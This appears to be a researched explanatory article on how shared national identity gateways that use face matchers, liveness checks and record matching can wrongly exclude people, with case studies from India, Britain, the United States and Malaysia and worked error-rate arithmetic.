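# Single points of failure when one AI system controls access to many public services

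## How one identity check comes to control access to many services

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. Engineers use the term for a pump or a power line with no spare. Since about 2000, governments have been building something similar into public administration. A person who wants to file a tax return, claim a benefit or renew a driving licence online now often has to pass the same identity check for all three. Such a check is a shared gateway, meaning one system that a person must pass to reach several public services.

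Most of these gateways use artificial intelligence for some steps. Models compare faces and fingerprints, test whether a video shows a live person, link names to files and, in some places, help to decide who gets money. Other steps, such as a password check or a texted code, use ordinary software, which can also fail. It therefore helps to identify which steps of a visit use models before blaming a model for a failure.

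### Five steps behind one visit

Suppose a woman called Ruth wants to claim help with her rent through a government website.

An identity system begins with enrolment, the first registration of a person, including any face, fingerprint or iris record. Aadhaar, India's national identity system, takes all three. In June 2026, Malaysia added a live check at the kiosks where people register for MyDigital ID, the national digital identity. Software there compares each applicant's face with the national registration records (Astro Awani, *MyDigital ID perkenal semakan biometrik wajah masa nyata, perkukuh keselamatan identiti digital*, 2026). This software is a matcher, a model that scores how alike two biometric samples are.

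Identity proofing means checking, usually once, that a person is who they say they are. On a phone, it often happens in the same sitting as enrolment. *Managing digital identity* (2026), from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, sets out the usual routine. The applicant scans the printed page and chip of their passport, then records a short video of their face. One model compares the face in the video with the one in the passport. A second model runs a liveness check, which tests whether a live person, rather than a copy or a generated image, is in front of the camera.

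A matcher produces a score, and the people who run it choose a threshold above which the system accepts a match. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 80. Ruth's video scores 74 against her nine-year-old passport photograph, so the system turns her away. This is a false non-match, the rejection of the right person. Another woman with a similar face claims to be Ruth, scores 83 and gets in. This is a false match, the acceptance of the wrong person. Lowering the threshold to 70 would admit Ruth but also more impostors, while raising it to 85 would stop this impostor but refuse more people like Ruth. Because the impostor scored higher than Ruth, no threshold can admit Ruth and keep the impostor out. A better matcher can reduce both errors, but someone still has to decide which error to prefer, and at national scale even a small refusal rate affects a great many people.

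When Ruth comes back next month, she goes through authentication, the check that the same person has returned. This step may involve no government AI. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, asks for a password and a second method, according to its *Press Kit*. In September 2026 the Government Digital Service announced that GOV.UK One Login, the British equivalent, now also accepts a passkey, a credential the user unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a passcode. A passkey shows that the person signing in can unlock Ruth's device, which is good evidence that it is Ruth.

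In India, a customer at a ration shop, which sells subsidised food, authenticates through Aadhaar each time he collects his staples, so a failure can occur on any visit. Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2026), of the consultancy MicroSave, argue that exclusion now happens mostly at authentication and no longer at enrolment. They give no count to support this, but the mechanism is easy to see because a person enrols once and authenticates for life.

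The next step is record matching, which links a verified person to the correct file in a department's own system. The National Audit Office's main technical finding is that verifying someone's identity does not do this. In its example, a man proves he is John Smith, but four departments hold seven records for him under names such as "J. Smith", "John H. Smith" and "Smith J.J.", with reference numbers that mostly disagree and are sometimes wrong. Somebody must find the right John Smith in each system, then separately connect the seven records to one another. Britain has no common number for either task. Health services use an NHS number (of which there are three separate systems), pensions and benefits use a National Insurance number, self-assessed tax has its own reference, and a passport number changes at every renewal.

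Departments can use a statistical model for part of the work of matching records. The model estimates how likely two records are to describe the same person. Like a face matcher, it can wrongly match two different people or fail to match the same person, so Ruth can pass every identity check and still reach someone else's file or an empty one.

A single number for every service would make records easier to link, but it would also create security and privacy risks. The National Audit Office points to the US Social Security number, which is a frequent target for data breaches and fraud because so many databases store it. India now lets people generate temporary tokens to use in place of the Aadhaar number. Austria issues a different token for each sector, so that officials cannot link a person's records by matching tokens.

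The last step is the eligibility decision. Once Ruth's identity is confirmed, the department checks whether her income and rent qualify her. It may use an eligibility model, which is a rule or statistical model that decides, or helps to decide, who gets a service or is investigated. The model can be as simple as an income limit, or it can be a risk score that Ruth never sees.

### Why governments share one gateway

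The main argument for sharing one identity check across services is that it avoids duplicate work. In August 2026 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to adopt Login.gov as the universal sign-on for the public. In the order, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, the office's director, Russell Vought (2026), argued that agencies needlessly check people whose existing verification would have been enough, often at significant cost. He added that they pay commercial vendors to confirm facts for which the government may hold the official record. He also expects better security, because one large system can roll out new defences against fraud to everybody at once.

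Britain's Cabinet Office had made much the same case. It counted 191 ways to set up an account on government services and 44 sign-in methods, and estimated that a single login would save £700 million. Tech Monitor pointed out that the Cabinet Office did not say over what period, or how it had reached the figure. Vought's order contains no savings figure. The duplication is real, but the size of any saving has not been established.

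The National Audit Office accepts that a well-designed system can reduce fraud by collecting less data and spotting unusual activity sooner. It adds that poor design choices could increase risks and reduce resilience.

### India, Britain and the United States

India's Aadhaar is the largest of the three gateways. Nearly 550 organisations rely on it, including banks, telecoms companies and government services. Chakraborty and colleagues put its traffic at more than 90 million authentications a day, and more than 150 billion since it began.

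Britain is still building its gateway, and its earlier attempts are not encouraging. The Government Gateway, launched in 2001, served 227 public services at its peak in 2011. A national identity card scheme issued fewer than 15,000 cards before the government cancelled it. GOV.UK Verify, which relied on private companies to check people's identities, closed in 2023 with almost 10 million accounts but only 27 services. The National Audit Office's explanation is that Verify never resolved how identity worked from end to end across government.

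GOV.UK One Login is the current attempt to let people prove their identity once and reuse the result across services. By March 2026 it gave over 16.6 million people access to over 220 services, according to the Government Digital Service's *How GDS and DWP worked together to improve GOV.UK One Login* (2026). New individual customers of HMRC, the tax authority, have signed up through it since 9 February, and HMRC (2026) says it will eventually be the single way to access all government services online. That is still some way off. The old Government Gateway login had over 56 million active accounts in the year to March 2025, and the health service has a separate login, not connected to One Login, with more than 45 million people registered.

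In July 2026 the government dropped a separate plan for a government-issued digital identity. Under the version it consulted on that March, the identity would have been a free, voluntary credential in an app on the holder's phone, built on systems such as One Login. The scheme was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years and had drawn nearly 3 million signatures against it, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). A spokesperson for the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the money and effort would go to needs such as the cost of living, as New Vision reported in *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). The decision ended the plan for the credential, but the shared gateway, One Login, remains in use.

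The United States has two gateways, Login.gov and ID.me. Congress required a single sign-on platform for government websites, and the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for federal agencies, launched Login.gov in 2017. According to its *Program Roadmap* (2025), Login.gov has over 100 million accounts, handles more than 500 million sign-ins a year and serves 54 agencies and states. ID.me, a private company, does the same job. The Treasury gave it a five-year agreement worth $1 billion in late December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *US Treasury awards ID.me $1B five-year contract*.

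Which agencies use which is less tidy than the August order suggests:

- TreasuryDirect, the only electronic platform for buying and redeeming US savings bonds, began to require ID.me in the last week of October 2026, about eight weeks after Vought signed his order.
- The Internal Revenue Service says that taxpayers may use either. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren reply that it still tells people they need ID.me for most accounts, as FedScoop reported in *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* (2026).
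- Veterans Affairs chose to accept either, and Social Security moved its online accounts to Login.gov; Biometric Update covered both changes in 2024. By January 2026 ID.me counted both agencies among its customers.
- Medicare.gov, the website of the public health insurance programme for older Americans, has a contract with ID.me.

Vought's order lets agencies keep another provider where Login.gov cannot serve a group, such as young people or Americans abroad with few official records, or where a switch would burden many existing users. Agencies must phase out any other providers, and they have two years to put Login.gov on every website the order covers. Meanwhile, having two gateways does little for a retired bondholder who cannot get through ID.me, because TreasuryDirect accepts only ID.me.

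The National Audit Office's comparison groups countries by who runs the identity system. In Estonia and Singapore, the state issues and governs the identity. In Denmark and Norway, the state sets the standards and banks provide the service. Australia and the European Union write common rules under which several public and private providers can operate. The office finds that some countries are moving from highly centralised state systems towards ones in which government sets the rules and private firms do much of the delivery.

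A country can rely on a single identity gateway whether the gateway is publicly or privately run. In Norway, banks jointly operate one identity, BankID, which both government and industry rely on, so it is a shared gateway just as Singapore's is. The National Audit Office lists protections "that avoid single points of failure" among the features of widely adopted systems, but readers cannot tell from its ownership categories which countries have those protections.

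### Malaysia: from optional to hard to avoid

MyDigital ID gives Malaysians one password and one identity for many websites. *Govt Considers Making MyDigital ID Registration Mandatory* (Chee, 2025) reports that sign-up was optional in July 2025 and only about 2.8 million people had registered. Services then joined one at a time, according to announcements collected by MyDigital ID. The student loan agency announced its integration in October 2025, mobile operators began building the check into their apps in December, and the immigration app followed in January.

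The Road Transport Department went further by making MyDigital ID the only way for adults to log in to MyJPJ, its app for road tax, fines and licence renewals. The change took effect on 1 May 2026 after two postponements. The health ministry did the same with its MyVAS system from 1 August, according to a MyVAS notice (2026).

Registrations reached almost 10 million in mid-February, 12 million at the start of May and 14.2 million by October, the last figure from The Star's *MyDigital ID hits 14.2 million registrations with over 82 million logins* (2026). Most of the growth came before the MyJPJ rule took effect, though much of it may have come after the department announced the rule in November 2025, so the totals don show how many people wanted the ID and how many registered because of the coming deadline. Some did register because of the rule. A 65-year-old pensioner told reporters that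 he had registered only because MyJPJ required it, according to a story on Newswav's *MyJPJ* page.

Reports from the weekend of the switch also differed. Bernama's *MyDigital ID Single Sign-On for MyJPJ App Running Smoothly* (2026) reported the operator's announcement that the system was running without technical disruptions and that seven million MyJPJ users had logged in. The Star's *MyJPJ login switch to MyDigital ID hits snags* (2026) quoted a user who had to revoke his identity and register again. Both reports can be true, because a platform can stay up all weekend while some users cannot log in.

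In Malaysia, the physical identity card still works at counters, and on 4 December 2026 the finance ministry said it was testing MyDigital ID with banks and not yet considering making it compulsory there, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MyDigital ID financial integration under way, says ministry* (2026). But the prime minister wants 95% of federal services fully online by 2030, with MyDigital ID as the means of access, as Kathirgugan (2026) noted in *One ID to rule them all*, a critical opinion piece. As services move online, counters become less useful to people who cannot log in.

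### Three ways a gateway fails

If a gateway stops working, nobody gets through, entitled or not, however good the matcher is. The National Audit Office gives the example of a person who cannot file a tax return by the legal deadline because the identity service is down, and says the government will need to define clearly who is responsible when that happens.

A gateway makes an exclusion error when it refuses an entitled person, whether because of a false non-match, a lost record or a bad eligibility rule. If tax, pensions and housing each ran their own check, Ruth might fail one and pass the others, but a shared gateway that wrongly refuses her does so for all three. This is correlated failure, meaning failures that occur together more often than chance would produce. It is the main worry about monoculture, in which many decisions come from the same model or from models that share components.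 The harm depends on whether Ruth has a fallback, which is another route to the service for someone whom the main check refuses or cannot serve.

A gateway can also make an inclusion error, which means accepting a person who is not entitled. Login.gov advertises "Proof once, use everywhere" in its roadmap, and a false match at the proofing step is reused in the same way as a correct one. The impostor then holds a verified account, and each department that trusts the gateway has less reason to check again.

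## How a small error rate becomes a large number of refusals

A matcher that wrongly refuses 1% of people is probably accurate enough for an office with a few hundred visitors. If it controls access to a whole country's tax, housing and welfare services, the same 1% means hundreds of thousands of refusals at the first try. How many of those people eventually get through depends on whether the same people fail every time, which the percentage does not show.

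### From two photographs to a yes or no

Patrick Grother tests face recognition software at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. His talk to engineers, *Face Recognition* (2026), describes how the software compares two photographs. It first finds the face in each photograph and straightens it. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. Finally, the software compares the two templates and produces a single score. The vendor builds all of this, but the system's owner sets the threshold that the score must reach, which Grother treats as a policy choice.

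Testers measure the two errors on separate sets of comparisons. Genuine comparisons pair two samples from one person, while impostor comparisons pair samples from two different people. For a threshold T:

false match rate = impostor comparisons that score T or higher ÷ all impostor comparisons

false non-match rate = genuine comparisons that score below T ÷ all genuine comparisons

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests general-purpose AI models on face comparison, uses these standard definitions and computes both rates at 201 thresholds. The trade-off follows from the formulas, because raising T can turn an acceptance into a refusal but never the reverse. Better pictures or a better matcher can reduce both errors.

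*A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) reports error rates for a drone that obeys only its enrolled operator. On still photographs, a threshold of 0.18 made the false acceptance and false rejection rates equal, at 0.32%. On the drone's own video, the same threshold refused the operator 7.3% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.55, the setting used in flight, increased refusals to 35.1%. The study had only one operator, so it cannot predict the rates for a national gateway. Still, the increase from 0.32% to 7.3% came from worse pictures alone, and a government that buys a matcher because of its benchmark score should expect a similar increase.

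Official rules limit both errors but balance them differently. *Position* (2026), a paper about age-estimation software, collects the figures. For most US federal identity proofing, NIST's guidelines allow at most 1 false match in 10,000 impostor comparisons and require a false non-match rate below 5%. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which checks travellers at the EU's external borders, allows 1 false match in 2,000 but requires a false non-match rate below 1%. The US rule therefore allows a fifth as many false matches as the EU rule, but five times as many refusals of the right person. A US gateway could refuse nearly one in twenty genuine applicants at the matching step and still comply.

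### An illustration: 40 million adults, three attempts

A hypothetical country has 40 million adults, and one face check controls access to its public services. The check wrongly refuses 1% of first attempts, and everyone gets three attempts.

At the first attempt, 400,000 people fail. Suppose that each attempt is independent of the last, like a new roll of a die. Then 1% of those people fail again, and 1% of the remainder fail a third time:

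40,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 40 people

One clerk could sort out 40 people in a week.

Suppose instead that half of the first refusals come from people whom the matcher never accepts. These 200,000 people, 0.5% of adults, also fail the second and third attempts. The other 39.8 million adults account for the remaining 200,000 first refusals, a rate of about 0.5%, and only about five of them fail three times in a row. In total, about 200,000 people are locked out, 5,000 times as many as before. The matcher's error rate is 1% in both cases, so a test that reports only the average would not show the difference.

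If person i has a probability pᵢ of being refused at each attempt, the share of people refused on all k attempts is the average of pᵢᵏ over everyone. This share equals the average refusal rate raised to the power k if everyone has the same pᵢ, and is larger if pᵢ varies between people.

Failures can be concentrated in a small group even if no one fails every time. Suppose that 1% of adults, 400,000 people, each fail half the time. They would produce 200,000 first refusals, and 50,000 of them would fail three times in a row. A fourth attempt would cut that to 25,000, but each extra attempt also gives an impostor another chance.

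When NIST published a large study of face recognition in 2019, Grother said that a false negative in a one-to-one check might be merely an inconvenience. If a phone fails to unlock, he said, "the issue can usually be remediated by a second attempt". A second attempt can fix a refusal caused by a blink or a bad angle, but the harm a gateway does depends on how many refusals retrying won't fix.

### People whom the matcher keeps refusing

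Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, used telephone recordings from a NIST evaluation to test a long-held suspicion among voice recognition researchers that a few speakers cause most of the errors. They called speakers whom systems recognise well sheep and speakers whom systems tend to miss goats. Among 39 women with at least five test recordings each, the scores for matching a recording to the correct speaker depended on who was speaking, and the result was very unlikely to be due to chance. When the system was set to miss 1% of genuine speakers, the most goat-like quarter of the women accounted for 75% of the misses.

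The often-cited 75% figure is the weaker half of the finding because it rests on only about five errors, 1% of the 535 genuine trials in the data. The evidence that speakers differ is much stronger because it uses all the scores. Doddington and colleagues also doubted that goats form a distinct class and thought a continuum more likely. They warned that some of the difference between speakers might come from the type of phone each one used.

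A 25/75 split does not produce mass lockouts on its own either. If everyone in the worst quarter of the invented country is equally likely to fail, ten million people have a 3% refusal rate, and 10,000,000 × 0.03³ = 270 of them fail three times. That is nearly seven times the 40 expected under independence, but far below 200,000. The number locked out depends on how many people fail half the time or nearly always, which an average over the worst quarter does not show.

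There are good reasons to expect face matching to reject some people repeatedly, because one of the two images usually stays the same from one attempt to the next. Ruth, the applicant with a nine-year-old passport photograph, can record a fresh video as often as she likes, but the software will compare it with the same old picture. Grother lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, childhood and injury as reasons good algorithms still fail. Retrying can help if the selfie was poor, but not if the problem is a poor passport photograph, ageing or injury.

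In one test of ageing, NIST had algorithms search for travellers in a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs, using 3.8 million photographs taken 10 to 15 years after the originals. Among people first photographed in their early teens and searched for ten years later, one algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Searching a gallery is harder than comparing two pictures, so these are not refusal rates for a gateway. The pattern carries over in part, because both tasks depend on the similarity the model measures between the old and new pictures. Recognition worked best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, and some algorithms did much better than others.

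Irises also differ from person to person. NIST's statistical models of how they change over time give each eye its own starting point and rate of drift, because a single line fitted to everyone's data would hide those differences.

### Differences by age, sex and origin

Developers submit face matchers to NIST, which tests them on government photographs and updates the rankings several times a year. The leaders changed little between January and the March 2026 edition, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The rankings show only which algorithms make the fewest errors overall. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists errors by group, in tables that date from March 2025.

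The two errors have different causes, and false non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's examples are cameras that underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people. According to the summary of NIST's 2019 report reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), Asian and American Indian people had more false non-matches on standardised police photographs than Black and white people, who had the fewest. On lower-quality border photographs, false non-matches were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean, and the effect was stronger in older people. So a department cannot use a test on police photographs to predict which groups its own phone-based check will refuse.

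False match rates vary between groups even when the pictures are excellent. NIST attributes false matches mainly to faces that are alike, and adds that a group's scores can be higher if it is under-represented in the training images. Grother's 2026 talk includes figures for one algorithm at one worldwide threshold, set to give about 1 false match in 33,000 overall. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were both born in Poland, and about 1 in 1,600, fifteen times as high, for pairs of men of the same age who were both born in Vietnam.

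*Position* reports that NIST's guidelines allow no demographic group an error rate more than 25% worse than the overall population's. If a regulator defined groups by country of birth, a gap like the one between Poland and Vietnam would exceed that limit many times over. An owner could raise the threshold until Vietnamese account holders had the intended protection, but the higher threshold would apply to everybody, so more genuine people of every origin would fail.

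Sex matters less consistently. In the border searches, the algorithm missed women more often than men, except among people enrolled in their teens.

### The whole check on people's own phones

NIST's rankings cover only the face-matching software. An applicant must also photograph an identity card, take a usable selfie, and pass a document check and a liveness check. Failing any of these steps can lead to a refusal. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, paid for a study of the whole process.

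*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports a GSA test of five commercial products. GSA recruited participants between August 2023 and April 2024, and 3,991 finished. For each product, in random order, participants used their own phones in their own surroundings to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. They were not told whether they had passed. The researchers reviewed the transactions by hand to screen out fraud, so nearly every refusal they counted was a mistake. They gave the vendors animal names to hide their identities.

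| Product | Genuine people refused | Margin for group differences | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones, refused more often |
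| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

The best product refused more than one genuine person in ten. In the invented country, it would refuse 4.2 million people at the first attempt. Even if attempts were independent, the most favourable assumption, about 46,000 people would fail three times.

Fatima and colleagues call a product equitable if no group's refusal rate falls outside the margin around the product's average. The margin is wide when groups are small, and the group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 participants. Badger could therefore have refused 22% of some group, against an average of 14.3%, and still have counted as equitable. Hedgehog also had no group outside its margin, although it refused more than half of all participants.

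The study left out people who gave up partway. Fatima and colleagues think this may make the refusal rates too low, since the dropouts may have been less comfortable with the technology. They did not report how often the products accepted frauds, so a product may look bad in the table partly because its vendor chose a strict threshold. They also defend remote checks in general, arguing that in-person visits are less convenient and that checks based only on a name, birth date and Social Security number are easier to defraud.

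The published figures also do not show why people were refused. Three of the five products used face matchers that NIST had tested, but the figures do not separate a failed match from a blurred card or a failed liveness check. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* promised full peer-reviewed results in 2025, and a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) that the final report would analyse every step. GSA does not appear to have published that report. The copy of Fatima and colleagues' paper in the National Science Foundation's repository has the same figures as the September 2024 preprint, which Nextgov/FCW described at the time as preliminary.

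The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the matching step separately. Its 1,633 volunteers took selfies on three recent smartphones, and vendors' software compared the selfies with the volunteers' identity documents. Performance again varied by vendor, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

### What liveness checks add

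Liveness checks are meant to stop deception, but they also refuse real people. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Researchers from DHS and the contractor SAIC photographed 634 paid volunteers on three phones and ran the images through nine commercial products, which the vendors had tuned to refuse 1% of live people.

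In good office light, with staff helping, the products wrongly refused 4% on average. When volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves, as people do at home, the average was 8%. In near darkness, with staff helping, it was 14%. A few bad products raised these averages, and the medians were 0%, 2% and 4%. Only one of the nine products kept its refusals below 3% on every phone in every setting.

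An applicant has to pass both the liveness check and the matcher, so the errors add up. If a matcher refuses 1% of genuine people and a liveness check refuses 8%, and the two errors are unrelated, then 0.99 × 0.92, or about 91%, pass both. Nearly 9% fail, which in the invented country is about 3.6 million people at the first attempt. That rate doesn't include any failures at the document check, and it is already close to the 10.5% for the best product in GSA's study.

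The results by phone model matter most for retries. In low light, one product refused 66% of live people photographed on an iPhone 14 and 4% of those photographed on a Samsung Galaxy S22. In office light, it refused almost nobody on either phone. A person with an iPhone in a dim flat could fail that check three times in five minutes for reasons unrelated to her face. She might be a "goat", in the sense used in the voice studies, only until she switched on a lamp or borrowed a phone, but somebody would have to tell her to do so. Good instructions can help people like her, and they are one of the less expensive improvements a gateway can make.

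### One change, every service

Each of these rates applies to a particular model at a particular threshold, and a shared gateway may use only one model and one threshold. When its operator changes either, the change affects both the next person who applies for a tax account and the next who applies for housing help. If departments ran separate checks, each would choose when to make the change and could first see its effects elsewhere.

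Changing the model without resetting the threshold would be a serious mistake, because each algorithm scores on its own scale. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through old and new algorithms. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair 0.4118, a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the pair higher, at 0.562, but that was a failed match on its scale. An operator who kept an old threshold after such a switch could refuse almost everyone or admit almost anyone.

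Even a careful update changes who is refused. A new version of a matcher from the identity company Entrust rose from 289th to 178th place on one of NIST's tests in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. Grother urges owners to replace old algorithms and lists keeping them as a risk, and he is surely right on average. But a new model with a lower average error rate can still refuse some people whom the old one accepted. If an operator tightens the threshold and first-attempt refusals in the invented country rise from 1% to 1.5%, another 200,000 people fail on their first attempt.

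The change affects more existing users if a service runs the matcher at every visit. Indian ration shops compare a fingerprint or face each time through Aadhaar, so after an update the system can refuse a customer it accepted the month before. GOV.UK One Login compares faces at identity proofing, and people who already have a verified account can continue to sign in with a password or passkey, so the change mostly affects new applicants.

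A single operator has the advantage of seeing every attempt, so it can spot a jump in refusals within hours. Finding the cause is harder because the operator does not know which of the refused people were genuine. A new model could cause the same jump by stopping more impostors or by refusing more people like Ruth. GSA could tell the difference in its study because it had recruited people whose identities it could check. An operator would need to test a similar panel before each change to the model or the threshold.

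## Whom national identity checks exclude

Operators cannot tell which of the people they refuse are who they claim to be, so most evidence on wrongful refusals comes from economists' household surveys, reporters who followed pensioners, and court cases brought by disabled people. Much of it is from India, because India required fingerprint checks for its largest welfare programme and one state let researchers randomise the order of the rollout.

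A person who leaves a counter with nothing often does not know which step failed. The matcher may have rejected her finger or face, or a liveness check may have asked for something she cannot do. The system may have confirmed her identity, but nobody had linked it to her benefit file. Or she may never have enrolled. A better matcher helps only with the first problem. In Jharkhand, where the randomised study took place, the economists traced most of the harm to benefit files that had not been linked to identities and to a stock-control rule, and could attribute little of it to the fingerprint matcher.

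### Worn fingerprints

*Infrastructures of exclusion*, from India Development Review, reports that Aadhaar's fingerprint check often fails for construction workers, domestic workers and farmers because years of manual work wear their fingerprints away. Fingerprints also change in old age and are not yet stable in children. In July 2026, a committee of India's parliament listed biometric failures among elderly people and manual labourers as a recurring problem in case studies from the states, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026).

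Counts of these failures are scarce. Singh and Chhatre (2018), in *Aadhaar Enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi*, found that 19,482 of Delhi's active ration cards, or 1.3%, failed authentication in March 2018. Fingerprint requests failed 0.5% of the time and iris requests 2%. One-time codes sent to a phone, an alternative for people whose fingerprints no longer scan, failed 18% of the time, 36 times as often as fingerprints. Some of that gap may come from who uses the codes, since people whose fingerprints scan well have little reason to ask for one.

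The 1.3% is a share of cards, and each card covers a household. In Jharkhand, any listed member with a linked Aadhaar number can give the fingerprint, so a large family has several chances. If failures are independent, five members who each fail one time in ten and all go to the shop will all fail on one visit in 100,000. An elderly couple who each fail half the time will both fail on one visit in four.

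Aadhilakshmi and her husband Kunnaiah Ram, who is 83, moved to Bengaluru about 30 years ago, and he found work there as a carpenter. When both their fingerprints failed at their regular ration shop, they each lost seven kilos of free rice a month, along with the cheap sugar, salt, palm oil and soap that came with it. This had gone on for six months when a reporter met them for *When the man knows you, the machine doesn't*, published by the People's Archive of Rural India.

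Delhi's government acknowledged the problem in 2021, when it let some households nominate another person to collect their food. Qualifying households included those in which every member had leprosy, a disability or another serious illness, and those whose biometrics failed even though their Aadhaar numbers were correctly linked, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric hardware failures prompt Delhi government to change rations collection rules*. Requiring every member to be affected makes sense for a household card, because one healthy member can pass the check for everyone.

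### A blink that some people cannot give

In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to an ICICI Bank branch to open an account. The staff insisted that she blink for the camera, but she could not, NDTV reported in *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*. KYC ("know your customer") is the identity check that Indian banks, phone companies and many other businesses must run on new customers.

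Some liveness checks ask people to blink, to rule out a printed photograph. Some people with burned eyelids cannot pass this check. Prasun was refused at this step, before the system could match her face, so her refusal was not a false non-match and changing the matcher's threshold would not have helped her.

Pragya Prasun and other acid attack survivors petitioned the Supreme Court of India. Amar Jain, who is blind, filed a separate petition, and the court decided the two together in *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (2025). The petitioners' lawyers explained where blind people get stuck in a typical online identity check. The app gives too little guidance on how to line up a face with the camera. It may flash a code on the screen for the customer to read aloud, or allow only 30 seconds to enter a texted code. Some checks also ask for a signature, on paper or with a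 mouse.

The regulators argued that they had never required customers to blink. The Reserve Bank of India told the court that bank officials could establish liveness by asking varied questions on a video call. The securities regulator listed nodding and facial expressions among the methods its firms use. The telecoms department had ended paper checks for new phone connections from January 2024, but it restored them for disabled customers that March, after Prasun complained. Even if all of this is true, bank staff still turned Prasun away. A regulator can permit several ways to show liveness, but customers are limited to the ones their bank uses.

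On 30 April 2025 the court found that these barriers deny disabled people equal access, in breach of India's disability law. It also held that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. It ordered the central bank to issue guidelines on other ways to show liveness, and the telecoms department to keep paper checks available. Regulated firms must have their systems audited for accessibility and include blind people when they test new apps. A designated officer must have the power to overrule automated rejections caused by accessibility problems. *Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025), a commentary by a New Delhi lawyer, blames the original design for not taking disabled users into account.

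The judgment covers KYC and online services, not fingerprint scanners in ration shops, but its subject matters for welfare because the systems depend on one another. A woman who cannot get a SIM card cannot receive the one-time code that Aadhaar offers when her fingerprint fails, and a woman without a bank account has nowhere to receive a cash benefit.

In one of its orders, the court told the authorities to let customers who have passed KYC once reuse the result with other firms through a central registry. This is an argument for sharing identity checks, because someone who needs a sighted helper and an hour to get through a face check is much better off doing it once than for every bank and insurer.

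### Records that nobody has joined up

India's ration system has the same record-matching problem as Britain's departments. The ration card and Aadhaar databases are separate, and somebody has to link each card to the Aadhaar numbers of the people on it, a step officials call "seeding". If a woman's ration card has her maiden name and her Aadhaar record has her married name, the mismatch may delay the link. Her fingerprint cannot resolve this, because it shows that she is the person in the Aadhaar record but not that the ration card is hers.

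Frontline staff usually can't fix a failed identity check. In Jharkhand, households had to link their Aadhaar numbers at special camps or apply at a government office, and ration shopkeepers had no role in the process. India Development Review's account, which draws on fieldwork in Latehar district, describes data stuck between the shops' machines, the ration databases and Aadhaar.

### What fingerprints did to food rations in Jharkhand

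India's Public Distribution System sells rice and wheat to some 800 million people. At the time of the experiment, it charged 80 to 90% less than the market price and cost roughly 1% of GDP. Many shopkeepers, known as dealers, sold the grain on the open market instead, where it fetched several times as much. One estimate is that 42% of the grain nationwide did not reach beneficiaries in 2011–12.

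Before the reform, a household in Jharkhand collected its grain by showing a paper card with a photograph of the head of the family. Neighbours sometimes collected for each other, some dealers kept their customers' cards, and officials rarely audited the books. In August 2016 the state began giving shops machines with fingerprint scanners. The dealer typed in a card number, and the machine listed the family members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to that card. One of those members then scanned a finger. After three failed scans, the customer could ask for a code by text message. If nobody on the card had a linked number, the list was empty and the dealer could not override the machine.

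In their working paper *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020, revised 2021), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar tested the reform by working with the state to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received it. The machines reached 87 sub-districts in the first wave and the other 45 the following spring. The study's ten districts were drawn at random from 17 of the state's 24, so the results represent 15.1 million people in 3.3 million households.

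The economists compared government records of the grain sent to each shop with what about 3,800 households said, in repeated interviews, they had received. The difference is leakage. Without the interviews, a fall in the grain sent out would look like a saving, whether it came from less theft or from fewer people receiving grain.

In the areas still waiting for machines, the state sent out goods worth Rs 579 per card each month in early 2017, but households received only Rs 463 worth, so about 20% leaked. In any given month, 15% of households received nothing. At most 3% of cards belonged to "ghosts", people who did not exist. Among the real households that never collected the food, only 1% said they had not needed it.

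The machines on their own did not save the state money or reduce leakage. Households received about the same on average, but the monthly cost of collecting it, in time and bus fares, rose from Rs 41 to about Rs 48. The number of wasted trips to the shop doubled.

Although the average does not show it, the chance that a household received nothing in a month rose by 2.4 percentage points in areas with machines. The economists calculate that nearly 300,000 people lost their food as a result. The 2.4-point estimate is uncertain by itself. Its standard error is 1.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 5 points.

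There is much stronger evidence for the result among households with no linked Aadhaar number. These made up 23% of households at the start and were poorer and less educated than the rest. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 15. The monthly value of what they received fell by Rs 49, about an eighth.

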